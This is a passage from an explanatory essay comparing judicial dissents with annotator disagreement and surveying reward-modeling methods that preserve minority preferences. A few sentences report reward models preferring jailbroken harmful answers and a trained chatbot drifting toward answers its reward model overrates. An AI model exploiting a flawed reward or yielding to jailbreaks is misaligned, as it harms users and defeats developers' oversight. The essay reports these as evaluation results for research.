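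The ideological gap between the dissenters and the later majority had the clearest effect on whether a dissent was mentioned. Her model places justices on a left–right scale based on their votes, and the average gap was 1.6 units. A dissent that cited few earlier decisions had about a 50% chance of being mentioned by the later majority when there was no gap, and about a 35% chance when the gap was one unit.

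Later majorities were also less likely to cite dissents with longer words and sentences, and this effect grew with the ideological distance between the majority and the dissenters. A majority that already agrees with the dissenters may be more willing to work through difficult prose.

Dissents were also more likely to be used later if they relied on earlier decisions that other judges kept citing with approval. But this advantage was gone by the time the ideological gap between the dissenters and the later majority reached one unit, so it applied mainly to majorities that already leaned the dissenters' way. The results did not support Smelcer's prediction that ideologically distant majorities would prefer weakly argued dissents because they are easier to adapt to a new purpose.

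Hinkle and Nelson tested whether memorable language makes later majorities more likely to cite a dissent, on the theory that judges can't use a dissent they have forgotten. They counted emotional words and distinctive words, meaning words that are rare in the Court's opinions. Later majorities more often cited dissents with more negative emotion or more distinctive words, while positive emotion had no clear effect.

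SCOTUSblog gives the example of Justice O'Connor's dissent in a 1983 abortion case from Akron, Ohio, which contained 55 negative words and 126 distinctive ones, compared with averages of 27 and 31. She proposed that courts should ask whether an abortion restriction places an "undue burden" on women, and the Court applied that test in 1992. Her choice of words can't have been the main reason, since the Court kept hearing abortion cases and she was still on it. Justices may also write more angrily about important issues, which the Court is more likely to revisit anyway. Hinkle and Nelson tried to separate strength of feeling from word choice by comparing dissents that end "I respectfully dissent" with those that end with the blunter "I dissent". They found no difference in later citations, but cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this.

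In Benjamin and Desmarais's model, each additional justice in the majority reduced the chance that the Court would later overturn the decision by about 19%. For a majority of a given size, the chance was 50% to 70% lower if its members spanned the ideological range than if they had similar views. Decisions about statutes were about 30% less likely to be overturned than decisions about the Constitution, which Congress can't easily correct. Each concurring opinion, in which a justice agrees with the result but gives separate reasons, raised the chance by about 32%.

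Benjamin and Desmarais can't tell whether later judges respect broad majorities or opinions that attract broad support are more moderate. Either way, the size of the original split is a useful clue to which decisions might not last, and it takes almost no effort to record.

**Lawyers can also find their next argument in a dissent.** *Evans v. Newton* (1966) concerned a park in Macon, Georgia, that a US senator had left to the city for white people only. The city eventually opened it to Black residents, and after a lawsuit it handed control to private trustees who would segregate it again. The Court ruled 6–3 that the park had to remain open to everyone. Justice Black dissented, arguing that the case was about a state's power to interpret wills. The senator's heirs then sued to get the land back, arguing that the will's conditions could no longer be met. In *Evans v. Abney* (1970), the Court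 ruled for the heirs, and Black wrote the majority opinion.

Baird and Jacobi (2009), in *How the Dissent Becomes the Majority*, use this case to illustrate their theory that dissenters sometimes point to an issue that could split the majority, and that lawyers respond by bringing cases that raise it. To test this, they looked at cases from 1953 to 1985 in which a dissenter raised the balance of power between the states and the federal government but the majority didn't. Six years later, each such dissent was associated with 0.20 additional majority opinions that relied on this issue in the same area of law. The outcomes also moved toward the dissenters' side, whether liberal or conservative, even after Baird and Jacobi controlled for changes in the ideology of the Court's middle justice.

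This is some of the best evidence that dissents can change results, but it isn't conclusive. Baird and Jacobi estimated the effect separately for each year after a dissent, and only the sixth year stood out. They had expected a delay of about that length, because new cases take time to reach the Court. But when several years are tested, one might stand out by chance. The effect on the number of cases is also statistically significant at the usual level only in a one-sided test, which is more lenient.

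### New judges or old arguments

The Court can adopt a dissent without the dissenter having changed any justice's mind. Four of the five justices who signed Kennedy's opinion in *Lawrence* had joined the Court after it decided *Bowers* in 1986, and the fifth, Stevens, had written the *Bowers* dissent that the opinion adopted.

*Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), which Smelcer counts as an implicit adoption, followed the same pattern. The Court used an argument from Justice White's dissent in a 1987 case to rule that juries in death penalty cases could hear about the harm to a victim's family. The majority consisted of the four justices who had dissented in 1987 and two who had joined the Court since.

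Benjamin and Desmarais found that the Court was more likely to overturn a decision when fewer of the justices who had made it were still serving. The ideological distance between the original majority and later Courts had no clear effect of its own in their model, although earlier research had found one.

Justices sometimes change sides. In *Evans v. Abney*, Justice White joined the three dissenters from 1966 and one new justice to form the majority, though he had previously voted against the dissenters. But he was voting on a different legal question, and the Court did not overturn its 1966 decision.

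If new justices usually provide the votes, the dissent contributes less. Smelcer theorizes that a well-argued dissent saves a later majority from having to build a legal argument from scratch. It may also affect how broad the new ruling is. In *Lawrence*, O'Connor agreed that the Texas law was unconstitutional, but only because it singled out same-sex couples, and she would have left *Bowers* standing. The majority protected everyone's intimate choices by adopting the reasoning in Stevens's *Bowers* dissent. The Court would probably have struck down the Texas law without his dissent, but perhaps on different grounds.

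**Later success doesn't prove that the dissenters were right.** The Court's new majority in *Evans v. Abney* let a public park revert to private owners rather than keep it open to everyone. O'Connor's "undue burden" test lasted 30 years before the Court discarded it in 2022, when it overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The features that predict later citation, such as sharing the new majority's politics or using angry words, are poor signs that a dissent was correct. Failure doesn't show that a dissenter was wrong either, because the Court may never have had a chance to reconsider the issue.

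### Dissent as a request for review

A dissent can have a much quicker effect by prompting another review of the case. The losing side in an appeals court can ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, but the Court rarely agrees. Epstein and colleagues examined all 650 requests from appeals court cases that the Court granted in its 1986 to 1993 terms and a random sample of 705 that it refused. After adjusting for this sampling, they found that the Court granted review in 9.0% of cases with a dissent from an appeals judge and 1.7% of cases without one.

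They did not control for other differences between the cases, but they note that studies with such controls have reached consistent results. Difficult cases are probably more likely both to divide judges and to interest the Supreme Court, so the dissent itself may account for only part of the gap. This matters more to a judge deciding whether to write a dissent than to a developer looking for the annotation decisions that most deserve a second look, because a split vote can help locate difficult cases whether or not it causes anyone to review them. Even so, the Court refused to hear 91% of the cases with a dissent.

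Some dissents have their effect before publication. Justices circulate drafts, and the majority may revise its opinion to answer a dissenter's objections or keep a wavering vote. Epstein and colleagues cite research showing that, in 37% of cases from the 1969 to 1985 terms, at least one justice switched sides between the first vote and the final decision, usually to join the majority. They suggest that the most damaging objections often lead to a compromise and never appear as dissents. If so, published dissents contain a disproportionate share of weaker objections, which would help explain why later judges so rarely cite them.

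Dissents also create work for the majority. In the three Supreme Court terms that Epstein and colleagues studied, majority opinions averaged 3,362 words with no dissent, 4,006 with one and 5,146 with two or more. Important cases tend to have both longer opinions and more dissents, so the team adjusted for this and other differences. After adjustment, a single dissent added about 1,000 words to signed opinions after oral argument if the majority mentioned it, but had no clear effect on length if it didn't. Most of the extra length therefore seems to come from answering the dissenter.

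On the appeals courts, majority opinions averaged 41% longer when a judge dissented, although the introduction to the paper reporting this figure gives the difference as about 20%. The adjusted estimate of the difference is nearly 1,400 words. Appeals judges know that a dissent makes work for their colleagues and may cause resentment, so they sometimes stay silent when they disagree. Epstein and colleagues call this "dissent aversion".

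### What carries over to annotation

Courts differ from annotation in several ways, so we shouldn't conclude that a developer will use about three in every 1,000 stored dissents. Some of these differences would raise the estimate and others would lower it.

Some differences between judges and annotators suggest that annotators' dissents will be even less useful. Judges explain their dissents, so a later majority can adopt the argument, as Kennedy did when he quoted a dissent. An annotator's click gives no argument unless the developer also collects reasons. Judges also have to decide that a dissent is worth the effort and friction, while an annotator can dissent by accident. Court records therefore leave out many of the weak and careless disagreements that are common in annotation datasets.

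Courts also have people with a strong interest in reviving old dissents. Lawyers search for arguments that might win, and each new case gives judges a chance to reconsider. A company has no one with a similar interest in its annotators' dissents, so without a rule that triggers a review, a stored dissent could sit in a database indefinitely. The volume of decisions makes this more likely. A project with tens of thousands of comparisons is more like the busy appeals courts, where judges almost never return to a dissent, than the Supreme Court.

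A developer can also replace old dissents more easily than a court can. If a company decides its AI system has become too blunt, it can ask new annotators, whose answers will reflect current opinion about current outputs. An old record is most valuable when the company can't collect that information again, for instance because the original annotators had rare expertise.

Other differences suggest that the court figures underestimate how often developers would use annotators' dissents. Supreme Court justices are reluctant to overturn precedent because people plan their lives around existing law. Developers have less reason to hesitate, and they retrain their systems far more often than the Court reverses itself, so they have more chances to use dissents they previously ignored.

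The unit of counting also differs, because the estimate applies to single dissents and one minority position among annotators may cover thousands of them. If 50 annotators consistently prefer franker medical advice across 2,000 comparisons, they might produce many thousands of dissents, all expressing one position. A developer who later acts on that position has used all of them. Researchers can reasonably follow court dissents one at a time because courts have nine judges and far fewer cases.

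Most importantly, a judicial dissent has no effect until a later court uses it, while a developer can let a minority position govern some cases from the first training run, as in the example of the college assistant. The court estimate therefore applies best to dissents that a developer stores in case they become useful later. For those, a chance of use near 0.3% would mean that each successful use has to justify recording more than 300 dissents. That may be acceptable for a vote count, which takes almost no effort to keep, but it is a demanding standard for a detailed record of who disagreed and why.

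## Keeping the spread of opinion without naming who holds what

A developer who stores only the vote count for each pair of answers, without recording who voted, can still train a reward model that represents disagreement. The model can give each answer a range of scores, or it can use several reward functions whose scores differ as the annotators' judgments did. A simpler option keeps one score per answer and narrows the gap between the two scores when annotators were split.

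### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning in 2023, in the same paper as the Borda count theorem. A distributional reward model should assign a wide spread of scores to an answer that some annotators would score high and others low.

The reward model has two versions. The mean-and-variance version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, which describe a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The categorical version outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1, so it can assign high probability to both ends and little to the middle.

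Both versions learn from ordinary comparisons. The predicted chance that an annotator picks answer A over answer B is the chance that a score drawn at random from A's spread is higher than one drawn from B's. For bell curves, this is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ is the function that converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The categorical version adds up the probabilities of all the score combinations in which A comes out ahead and counts ties as half. As with the Bradley–Terry model, training adjusts the outputs to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

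Simple choices between two answers can reveal a spread of opinion if each answer is compared with several others. Suppose a weak answer has a mean of −1 and a strong one has a mean of 1, both with a σ of 0.5. A third answer with a mean of 0 and the same σ would beat the weak answer 92% of the time and the strong one 8% of the time. If its σ were 2, those figures would be 69% and 31%. People probably disagree about an answer that often loses to bad answers and often beats good ones.

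The team tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The standard they used for each pair is hidden context. The first two columns below come from ordinary single-score models. The first shows how often the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick an AI system into answering harmfully. The last two columns come from the distributional models and show r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's scores. A lower r² suggests more hidden context.

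| Training labels | Prefers the jailbroken answer | Picks the more helpful answer | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest when the data mixed the two standards, so the method detected the conflict without a label for it. But an r² of 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and from harmlessness data alone in the other. r² is therefore useful for comparing datasets under the same version, but there is no fixed value below which a developer should worry.

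Modeling the spread didn't make the reward model safer by itself. When the team compared answers by their average scores, the two distributional models preferred the jailbroken answer slightly more often than the ordinary model did (30.5% and 32.1%, against 25.1%). They did better than the ordinary model only when the team used the low end of each answer's spread, which cut the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%.

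The team also had to strengthen the conflict before running the test. Most harmful prompts in the original data were in the harmlessness half, so a model could infer the standard from the prompt. To prevent this, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that the method can detect two conflicting instructions in roughly equal proportions, but a position held by 5% of annotators would leave a much weaker signal in the data.

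### Why votes alone don't determine the spread

The σ values from such a model are hard to interpret. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that every predicted vote share stays the same if we add the same number to every mean, or multiply every mean and every σ by the same positive number. If we double all the values in the example above, the third answer has a σ of 4 instead of 2 but still wins 69% and 31% of its comparisons, so votes alone can't show which σ is right, however many we collect.

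Real preference data makes this worse. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own unit of measurement, and a σ of 2 on one prompt may mean less disagreement than a σ of 1 on another. Many answers also appear in only one comparison. A 70/30 vote on a single pair fixes only the ratio of the score gap to the combined spread, at about 0.52. The gap could be 0.52 with a combined spread of 1, or 5.2 with a combined spread of 10, and either answer could account for most of the spread. The model has to estimate the rest from answers that look similar.

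Fang and colleagues found that predicting the spread of opinion adds little. Their plain Gaussian reward models performed about as well as Bradley–Terry models trained on the same vote shares, and the σ they predicted for an answer closely tracked its mean.

The formula also treats the two scores as independent, but people's scores usually aren't. Suppose half the annotators are harsh graders and half are generous, but all put A slightly above B. Each answer's scores vary widely, yet the vote is unanimous, and the formula can reproduce a unanimous vote only if the spreads are narrow relative to the gap between the average scores. Asking annotators to choose the best of three answers would help. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that three-way choices determine both the average scores and how the scores vary together, up to the choice of units.

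### Fixing the spread with coarse quality labels

Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding labels for single answers. They set two quality thresholds, which they call anchors, and each label records whether an answer is below both, between them or above both. This amounts to calling the answer bad, acceptable or good.

Suppose the anchors are at −1 and 1. If 84% of the labels for an answer put it above the low anchor and 16% put it above the high one, the anchors must lie one standard deviation on either side of the mean, so the mean is 0 and σ is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the anchors lie half a standard deviation on either side, so the mean is still 0 but σ is 2. In general, if z₁ and z₂ are the distances in standard deviations that correspond to the two shares, then

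σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁,

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the anchors. Two equations determine two unknowns, which is the whole of the first proof.

In a second proof, which covers limited data, Fang and colleagues show that any error in the estimated means or spreads raises the expected loss on the anchor labels by at least a fixed multiple of the error squared. A model that fits those labels well must therefore have estimates close to the true values. Under their smoothness assumptions, the error shrinks at the best rate possible for this type of estimation. The rate depends on the smaller of the two datasets, so extra comparisons can't make up for a shortage of quality labels.

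In the experiments, the anchors mostly helped. They raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the labels, on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Using half of the anchor labels gave nearly the same benefit. On a second test, PPE-P, the anchored version that did best on RewardBench scored 56.3%, compared with 59.3% for a Bradley–Terry model. When the reward models were used to train a chatbot, the plain Gaussian model soon began to reward answers that a larger reward model, used in place of human judges, scored poorly. The anchored versions avoided this problem throughout training.

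However, these results show little about disagreement among people, because the anchor labels came from models. The team scored each answer with another reward model or a DeepSeek language model, then divided the scores at two thresholds to make the labels. A single label per answer can't show how a population would split over it. The competing reward models also weren't given these labels, so some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger judge. To measure how widely annotators' opinions vary, a developer would have to ask several of them whether each answer clears each threshold.

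### Opinions with two peaks

A bell curve has a single peak in the middle, so if half the annotators rate an answer 0 out of 4 and the other half rate it 4, the best-fitting curve peaks at 2, a rating nobody gave. This kind of split is common. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Reward Models* that 24% of the answers in a version of HelpSteer2 with individual ratings received both low and high ratings for helpfulness.

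The reward model can represent split opinions because it doesn't assume that the spread of scores has a particular shape. It uses a technique from image generators, starting with a random number and refining it into a score over ten steps. Running it 32 times on the same answer gives 32 scores, which can form one cluster or several.

The model produced separate clusters more often when people disagreed about an answer. It did so for 37.6% of answers whose human helpfulness ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. But separate clusters are a weak sign that an answer is contested. Ratings were at least two points apart for 43% of all answers, and these figures imply that the share rises to only 53% among answers with separate clusters.

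The team also measured how far the predicted scores would have to move, on average, to match the human ratings. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 points on the five-level scale, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the dataset-wide spread of ratings for every answer. For correctness, the model also beat the baseline on this measure but did slightly worse than the baseline on two others.

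Wang and colleagues' model averaged 66.2 on a set of standard benchmarks, about the same as a Gaussian reward model (66.1) and better than a single-score model with the same training data and underlying language model (62.3). Another single-score model of similar size, Skywork-Reward-V2, reached 76.9. Training data seems to matter more than whether the model outputs a spread, at least on tests with one preferred answer per question.

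The spread was more useful for deciding which cases to review. The team set aside the 30% of helpfulness comparisons in one benchmark where the two answers' spreads were hardest to tell apart, and accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% on the rest. A developer could send the difficult cases to people.

### Several reward functions that split as annotators do

In their 2025 paper on pairwise calibration, Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement with a small set of reward functions. Each function gives every answer a single score and has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For any pair of answers, p is the share of annotators who prefer the first, and q is the total weight of the functions that score it higher. The set is perfectly calibrated if q equals p on every pair. Its calibration error is the average of (q − p)² over prompts and pairs of answers from the language model.

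Suppose a reward model consists of ten equally weighted functions, and a user wants advice after a breakup. If 70% of annotators prefer a gentle answer to a blunt one, seven of the functions should score the gentle answer higher. With only this pair to go on, the functions record nothing beyond the 70/30 split. Now suppose annotators also split 70/30 between gentle and blunt feedback on a short story. The same ten functions have to score this pair too, and they can match both splits whether or not the same seven functions favor the majority answer each time.

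| Breakup advice | Story feedback | Functions in set 1 | Functions in set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Gentle | 7 | 4 |
| Gentle | Blunt | 0 | 3 |
| Blunt | Gentle | 0 | 3 |
| Blunt | Blunt | 3 | 0 |

Both sets are perfectly calibrated. In set 1, three functions score the blunt answer higher both times, which looks like a preference for frankness that might extend to a third prompt. In set 2, three functions score gentle advice and blunt criticism higher, which is also a view someone could hold. Each function is coherent in the sense that one scoring rule produces all its choices, so it can't, for example, rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

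Halpern and colleagues look for any set that matches the vote shares. The shares don't link one person's votes across pairs, so they can't show which of two matching sets is closer to the real annotators.

**Ten functions can be a fairly good match.** Choosing k annotators at random and turning each one's preferences into a reward function amounts to polling k people. If p is the true share of annotators who prefer one response in a pair, the poll's expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one set of k functions must do as well as the average random set. For ten functions the limit is 0.025, equivalent to missing the true share by about 16 percentage points. A hundred functions would reduce this to 5 points.

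The proof shows that a good set exists but doesn't give a way to find one, because nobody can observe an annotator's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exact vote shares, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP.

A calibrated set might include a function that nearly everyone would find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues therefore define a function's disagreement score as the chance that it and a random annotator prefer different answers on a random pair. They prove that a developer can remove the functions furthest from the rest of the set while keeping the calibration error within a known limit. For any β of at least 2, the developer removes at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. Every remaining function then has a disagreement score of at most β times the lowest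 achievable score, plus (β + 1)√ε, where ε is the original calibration error. The new calibration error is at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

This guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so even the best function disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. Setting β to 3 lets the developer remove half the weight, but it raises the limit on disagreement to over 111%, which rules nothing out because disagreement can't exceed 100%. The theorem is more informative for large, accurate sets and questions on which most people agree. Disagreement scores also measure only how unusual a view is, so pruning by them could remove a harmless minority position as easily as a dangerous one.

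Halpern and colleagues build the set one function at a time. They train the first on the vote shares, then calculate, for each pair, how far the set's share is from the annotators' share. If 70% of annotators prefer A and the only function so far also ranks A higher, the set's share is 100%, which is 30 points too high. Training the second function on these errors pushes it toward B on that pair. They then readjust all the weights, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would match this vote exactly. Each further function requires another training run.

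They trained eight functions on each of four datasets, one of which used ten reward models in place of human annotators. On every dataset, sets of two to four functions had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single function. The improvement leveled off at around six functions.

The comparison favors the sets, though, because it considers only which answer a single function scores higher. A function that scores the majority's choice higher on a 70/30 pair is counted as predicting 100%, for a squared error of 0.09. A Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares can predict 70% for that pair, with no error. A developer who only wants accurate percentages therefore doesn't need several functions.

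Their advantage is that each function can train its own version of the AI system, while a single score trains one version that mostly gives the majority's answer. The developer can show users answers from several versions, or choose a version at random in proportion to its weight, so that the 30% see the kind of answer they prefer about 30% of the time. Users could also pick the version that suits them, but someone would first have to work out which views each version reflects.

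The versions may not differ much in substance. Halpern and colleagues had each function pick the best of 100 generated answers to "Is the bible based upon facts?" The first five functions all chose cautious answers that varied in length and emphasis. One language model had written all the candidates, so views it rarely expresses had little chance of appearing.

### One score with smaller gaps

The simplest compromise keeps a single score per answer but narrows the gap between answers' scores where people disagree. Training a Bradley–Terry model on vote shares instead of majority labels does this, and Fang and colleagues observed the smaller gaps in their own models. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) compares two ways of preserving disagreement about how severe cyberbullying comments are, and favors training on majority labels and adjusting the model's predictions afterwards.

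Both approaches need several votes on at least some items. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose a method for datasets with one human label per pair. They ask a language model, Llama 3 70B, to judge each pair ten times with some randomness, and convert the result into a margin:

m = |votes for A − 5| / 5.

A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, a 7–3 vote gives 0.4 and a tie gives 0. The training loss subtracts this margin from the score gap, so the reward model has to score the human's choice further above the alternative when the synthetic votes are lopsided than when they are close.

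To test the method, three annotators estimated how ten people would divide over each of 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs where the prompt allowed more than one good answer, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 pairs with a single correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The correlation rose most on the 25 pairs from PRISM, from 0.47 to 0.66, but fell slightly on some of the other datasets.

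The gains are modest, the test was small, and no actual population voted at any stage. A language model supplied the disagreement for training, and three people guessed at it for the test. The formula also ignores which answer the synthetic votes favor. If all ten votes go against the human's label, the margin is still 1, so training pushes hardest for the human's choice even though that label may well be a mistake or a minority view.

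Even with real votes, a small gap can reflect either indifference or strong opposition, and no rule can recover the minority's preferences from it. Padmakumar and colleagues describe the method as a pragmatic fix for developers who can't afford to collect new annotations, and acknowledge that it doesn't settle how to represent minority viewpoints fairly.

### Doubt that looks like disagreement

All these methods can mistake uncertainty for disagreement, because a 50/50 vote can come from random choices as well as from two firm camps. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that everyone wanted to say "neither" but had to pick one. It proves that anonymous votes can be identical in all three cases, so no method that uses only these votes can tell the cases apart. If people wanted to say "neither", the developer should find out what was wrong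 with the answers.

Two changes to data collection resolve this. Letting annotators abstain shows how many would say "neither". Asking them to judge the same pair again, already the first check on a dissent, shows how much of the disagreement persists. Saravanan and colleagues give an exact formula for this. Let D be the chance that two different annotators disagree on a pair, and S the chance that one annotator disagrees with their own earlier choice. Persistent disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 2(D − S).

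In a 70/30 split, two random annotators disagree 42% of the time. If people also contradict themselves 42% of the time when asked the same question again, persistent disagreement is zero and the split is all noise. If they never contradict themselves, persistent disagreement is 0.84, the highest value possible for a 70/30 split. The developer can calculate this without knowing who anyone is, as long as each person's two answers are linked.

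Measuring persistent disagreement for a single pair takes a lot of data. Under Saravanan and colleagues' worst-case bound, getting within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence requires about 3,500 repeated judgments and 14,000 single votes. A less cautious calculation still requires several hundred repeats. Preference datasets have perhaps four votes per pair, so a developer would have to pool many similar pairs and estimate it for a whole category, such as medical advice or political humor.

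Votes can also reflect habit or inattention, since annotators may lean toward the first answer they see or skim the longer one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, for any set of scores a developer might propose, some combination of attention and default choices would explain the same votes. Developers therefore can't identify the right scores by collecting more votes or training a larger reward model without further assumptions or a different kind of data.

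**Datasets with one label per comparison are the hardest case.** Pairwise calibration needs vote shares, so Halpern and colleagues could use only 3,217 pairs from OpenAI's summarization dataset, where most comparisons have a single label. Distributional preference learning can run on single labels, but it has to infer disagreement from conflicting choices on similar prompts. Wang and colleagues trained a version of their model on single-label comparisons, which have no ratings, so they made up ratings that placed every preferred answer exactly one point above the rejected one, whether the choice was obvious or contested.

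*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that disagreement predicted from the text alone correlated only moderately with the actual variation in ratings. The models often underestimated the division on items that split people into opposing camps, which are the items that matter most for preserving minority positions. The paper suggests using such predictions to decide which items should get more annotators. That is safer than treating the predicted spread as a record of what people think.

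Even a perfectly measured spread has limited use in a governing rule. The rule could use the size of the split, for instance to send any pair with a minority above 15% to a human reviewer. But for the college assistant, it would treat the 20% of students who need financial aid the same as a different 20% who dislike a paragraph's formatting. *Beyond Consensus* describes another family of models that learn a separate representation for each annotator and each item, so the developer must record at least which judgments came from the same person.

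## Recording named minority positions and the reasons for them

A developer who knows which judgments came from the same person can track a position across cases and name it for use in a governing rule. They could call the same set of votes "students who need financial aid", "type 3" or "cost comes first". Each name requires different data and can mislead in a different way.

### What a record should contain

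A later judge can use a court dissent because it records the case, the vote and the dissenter's reasons. A record of annotators' dissent needs the same information, plus a label for the position, the number of annotators who hold it and some evidence that they hold it consistently. Here is an invented record for the college assistant.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | A user asks how to spend the next month preparing to apply to college. Answer A covers essays and campus visits. Answer B covers them more briefly and adds a paragraph on Pell Grants and aid deadlines. |
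| Vote | 112 annotators preferred A and 38 preferred B |
| Label | Cost comes first |
| Reason, written at the time of the vote | "I nearly lost my grant because nobody told me there was a deadline." |
| Who holds it | 24 of the 30 annotators who had needed financial aid, and 14 of the other 120 |
| Stability | A week later, 33 of the 38 chose B again with the answers in the opposite order. Of those 33, 29 also preferred the answer with aid information in most of 12 related cases. |

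The label "students who need financial aid" would be wrong about 20 people here: the six who needed aid but preferred A, and the 14 who preferred B but had not needed aid.

Each record should cover a whole position and list the cases where it came up, because a separate record for every dissenting vote would produce thousands of near-identical entries. The record should also show which votes came from people and which came from a model, since some of the methods below fill in missing votes with predictions.

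### Naming by group

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) let a developer decide whose judgments count by choosing who sits on an imaginary jury. Their system rates how toxic social media comments are, but a reward model could use the same design. The training data contains 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators. Each annotator rated at least 20 comments from 0 to 4 and answered questions about their gender, race, politics and other characteristics.

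The model combines representations of the comment, the annotator's groups and the individual annotator to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws 100 matching juries from the real annotators, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and uses the median of these averages as the verdict. If many of the juries disagree with that verdict, the result depends heavily on which members of each group the system drew.

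A model that gave one prediction per comment was off from individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61. Group membership alone accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Some of the rest may reflect how harshly each person grades rather than what they believe, since Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which a simple adjustment for each annotator made predictions far more accurate.

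The ordinary model was also less accurate for some groups than others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. The full model's average errors for the same groups were 0.65 and 0.62.

In a second study, 16 moderators of online communities designed their own juries. They gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the share of seats that the dataset implicitly gave them. On average, their juries reversed the ordinary classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. The juries' decisions also came from a different model than the ordinary classifier, so the choice of jurors may not explain all of the reversals.

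The main danger of labeling minority positions by group is stereotyping. Gordon and colleagues model individuals partly to avoid the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming each member of a group shares the group's average view. Their interface also shows how each juror compares with others in the same group. Even so, a developer who reserves six jury seats for women is using gender as a stand-in for opinion.

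The jurors also never see the comments they "vote" on, so the system might attribute a view to a real person who disagrees with it. Gordon and colleagues recommend checking the model's accuracy separately for each group and having the people it represents take part in audits. They also want developers to publish the composition of their juries, because a developer could leave out an important group or choose racist jurors.

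### One national label, several positions

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the question of when Malaysia became independent to illustrate the problem. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Both dates are defensible, and a developer can't tell which one an annotator has in mind just from knowing that they are Malaysian. The best answer here is probably one that explains both dates.

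Other disagreements are harder to resolve this way. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 Merdeka Center survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% favored equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, but 65% of those from East Malaysia (mainly Sabah and Sarawak) favored equal treatment, so a record labeled "the Malaysian position" would describe neither group.

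In one study, 20 Malaysians judged AI-generated answers to 107 prompts about topics such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three answers as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. For 85 prompts (79%), two or more answers each won approval from at least two participants, so a system that kept only the most popular answer would have discarded another with majority support.

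However, this figure is weak evidence of competing positions. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Participants also accepted more than one answer to the same prompt in 70% of their judgments. For example, on a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted practical advice about corporate norms, and two of them also accepted an answer about the tension between those norms and the national language. These two were content with either approach, so there was no dissent to record.

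The written explanations are more useful because they show what people valued in each answer. Having people rate each answer separately is also worth copying, because it keeps those who would accept either answer from being counted as holding a minority position.

### Naming by learned type

A developer can also use a model to identify the positions. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that infers what kind of preferences someone has from a few of their comparisons, without information about who they are.

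In this method, an encoder summarizes several of one person's choices as a list of numbers, z, and estimates the uncertainty in those numbers. The list is called a latent variable because nobody observes it directly. A reward model then scores each answer using both the text and z, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores into choice probabilities as usual.

Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes the encoder when its estimates of z differ from a standard normal distribution. People with similar preferences should have similar values of z, and each cluster of values is a learned type.

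Poddar and colleagues made up users because they couldn't find a large dataset of real people with conflicting preferences. One user always chose the more helpful answer and another the more honest one, according to existing scores for each quality. With GPT-2, a small language model, their method predicted 74.75% of choices correctly, compared with 49.84% for an ordinary reward model. The gap was this large in large part because the team removed pairs on which the users agreed, so a single score could match only one user's choice on each remaining pair. With four made-up users, who sometimes agreed, the gap was smaller, at 61.49% against 53.48%.

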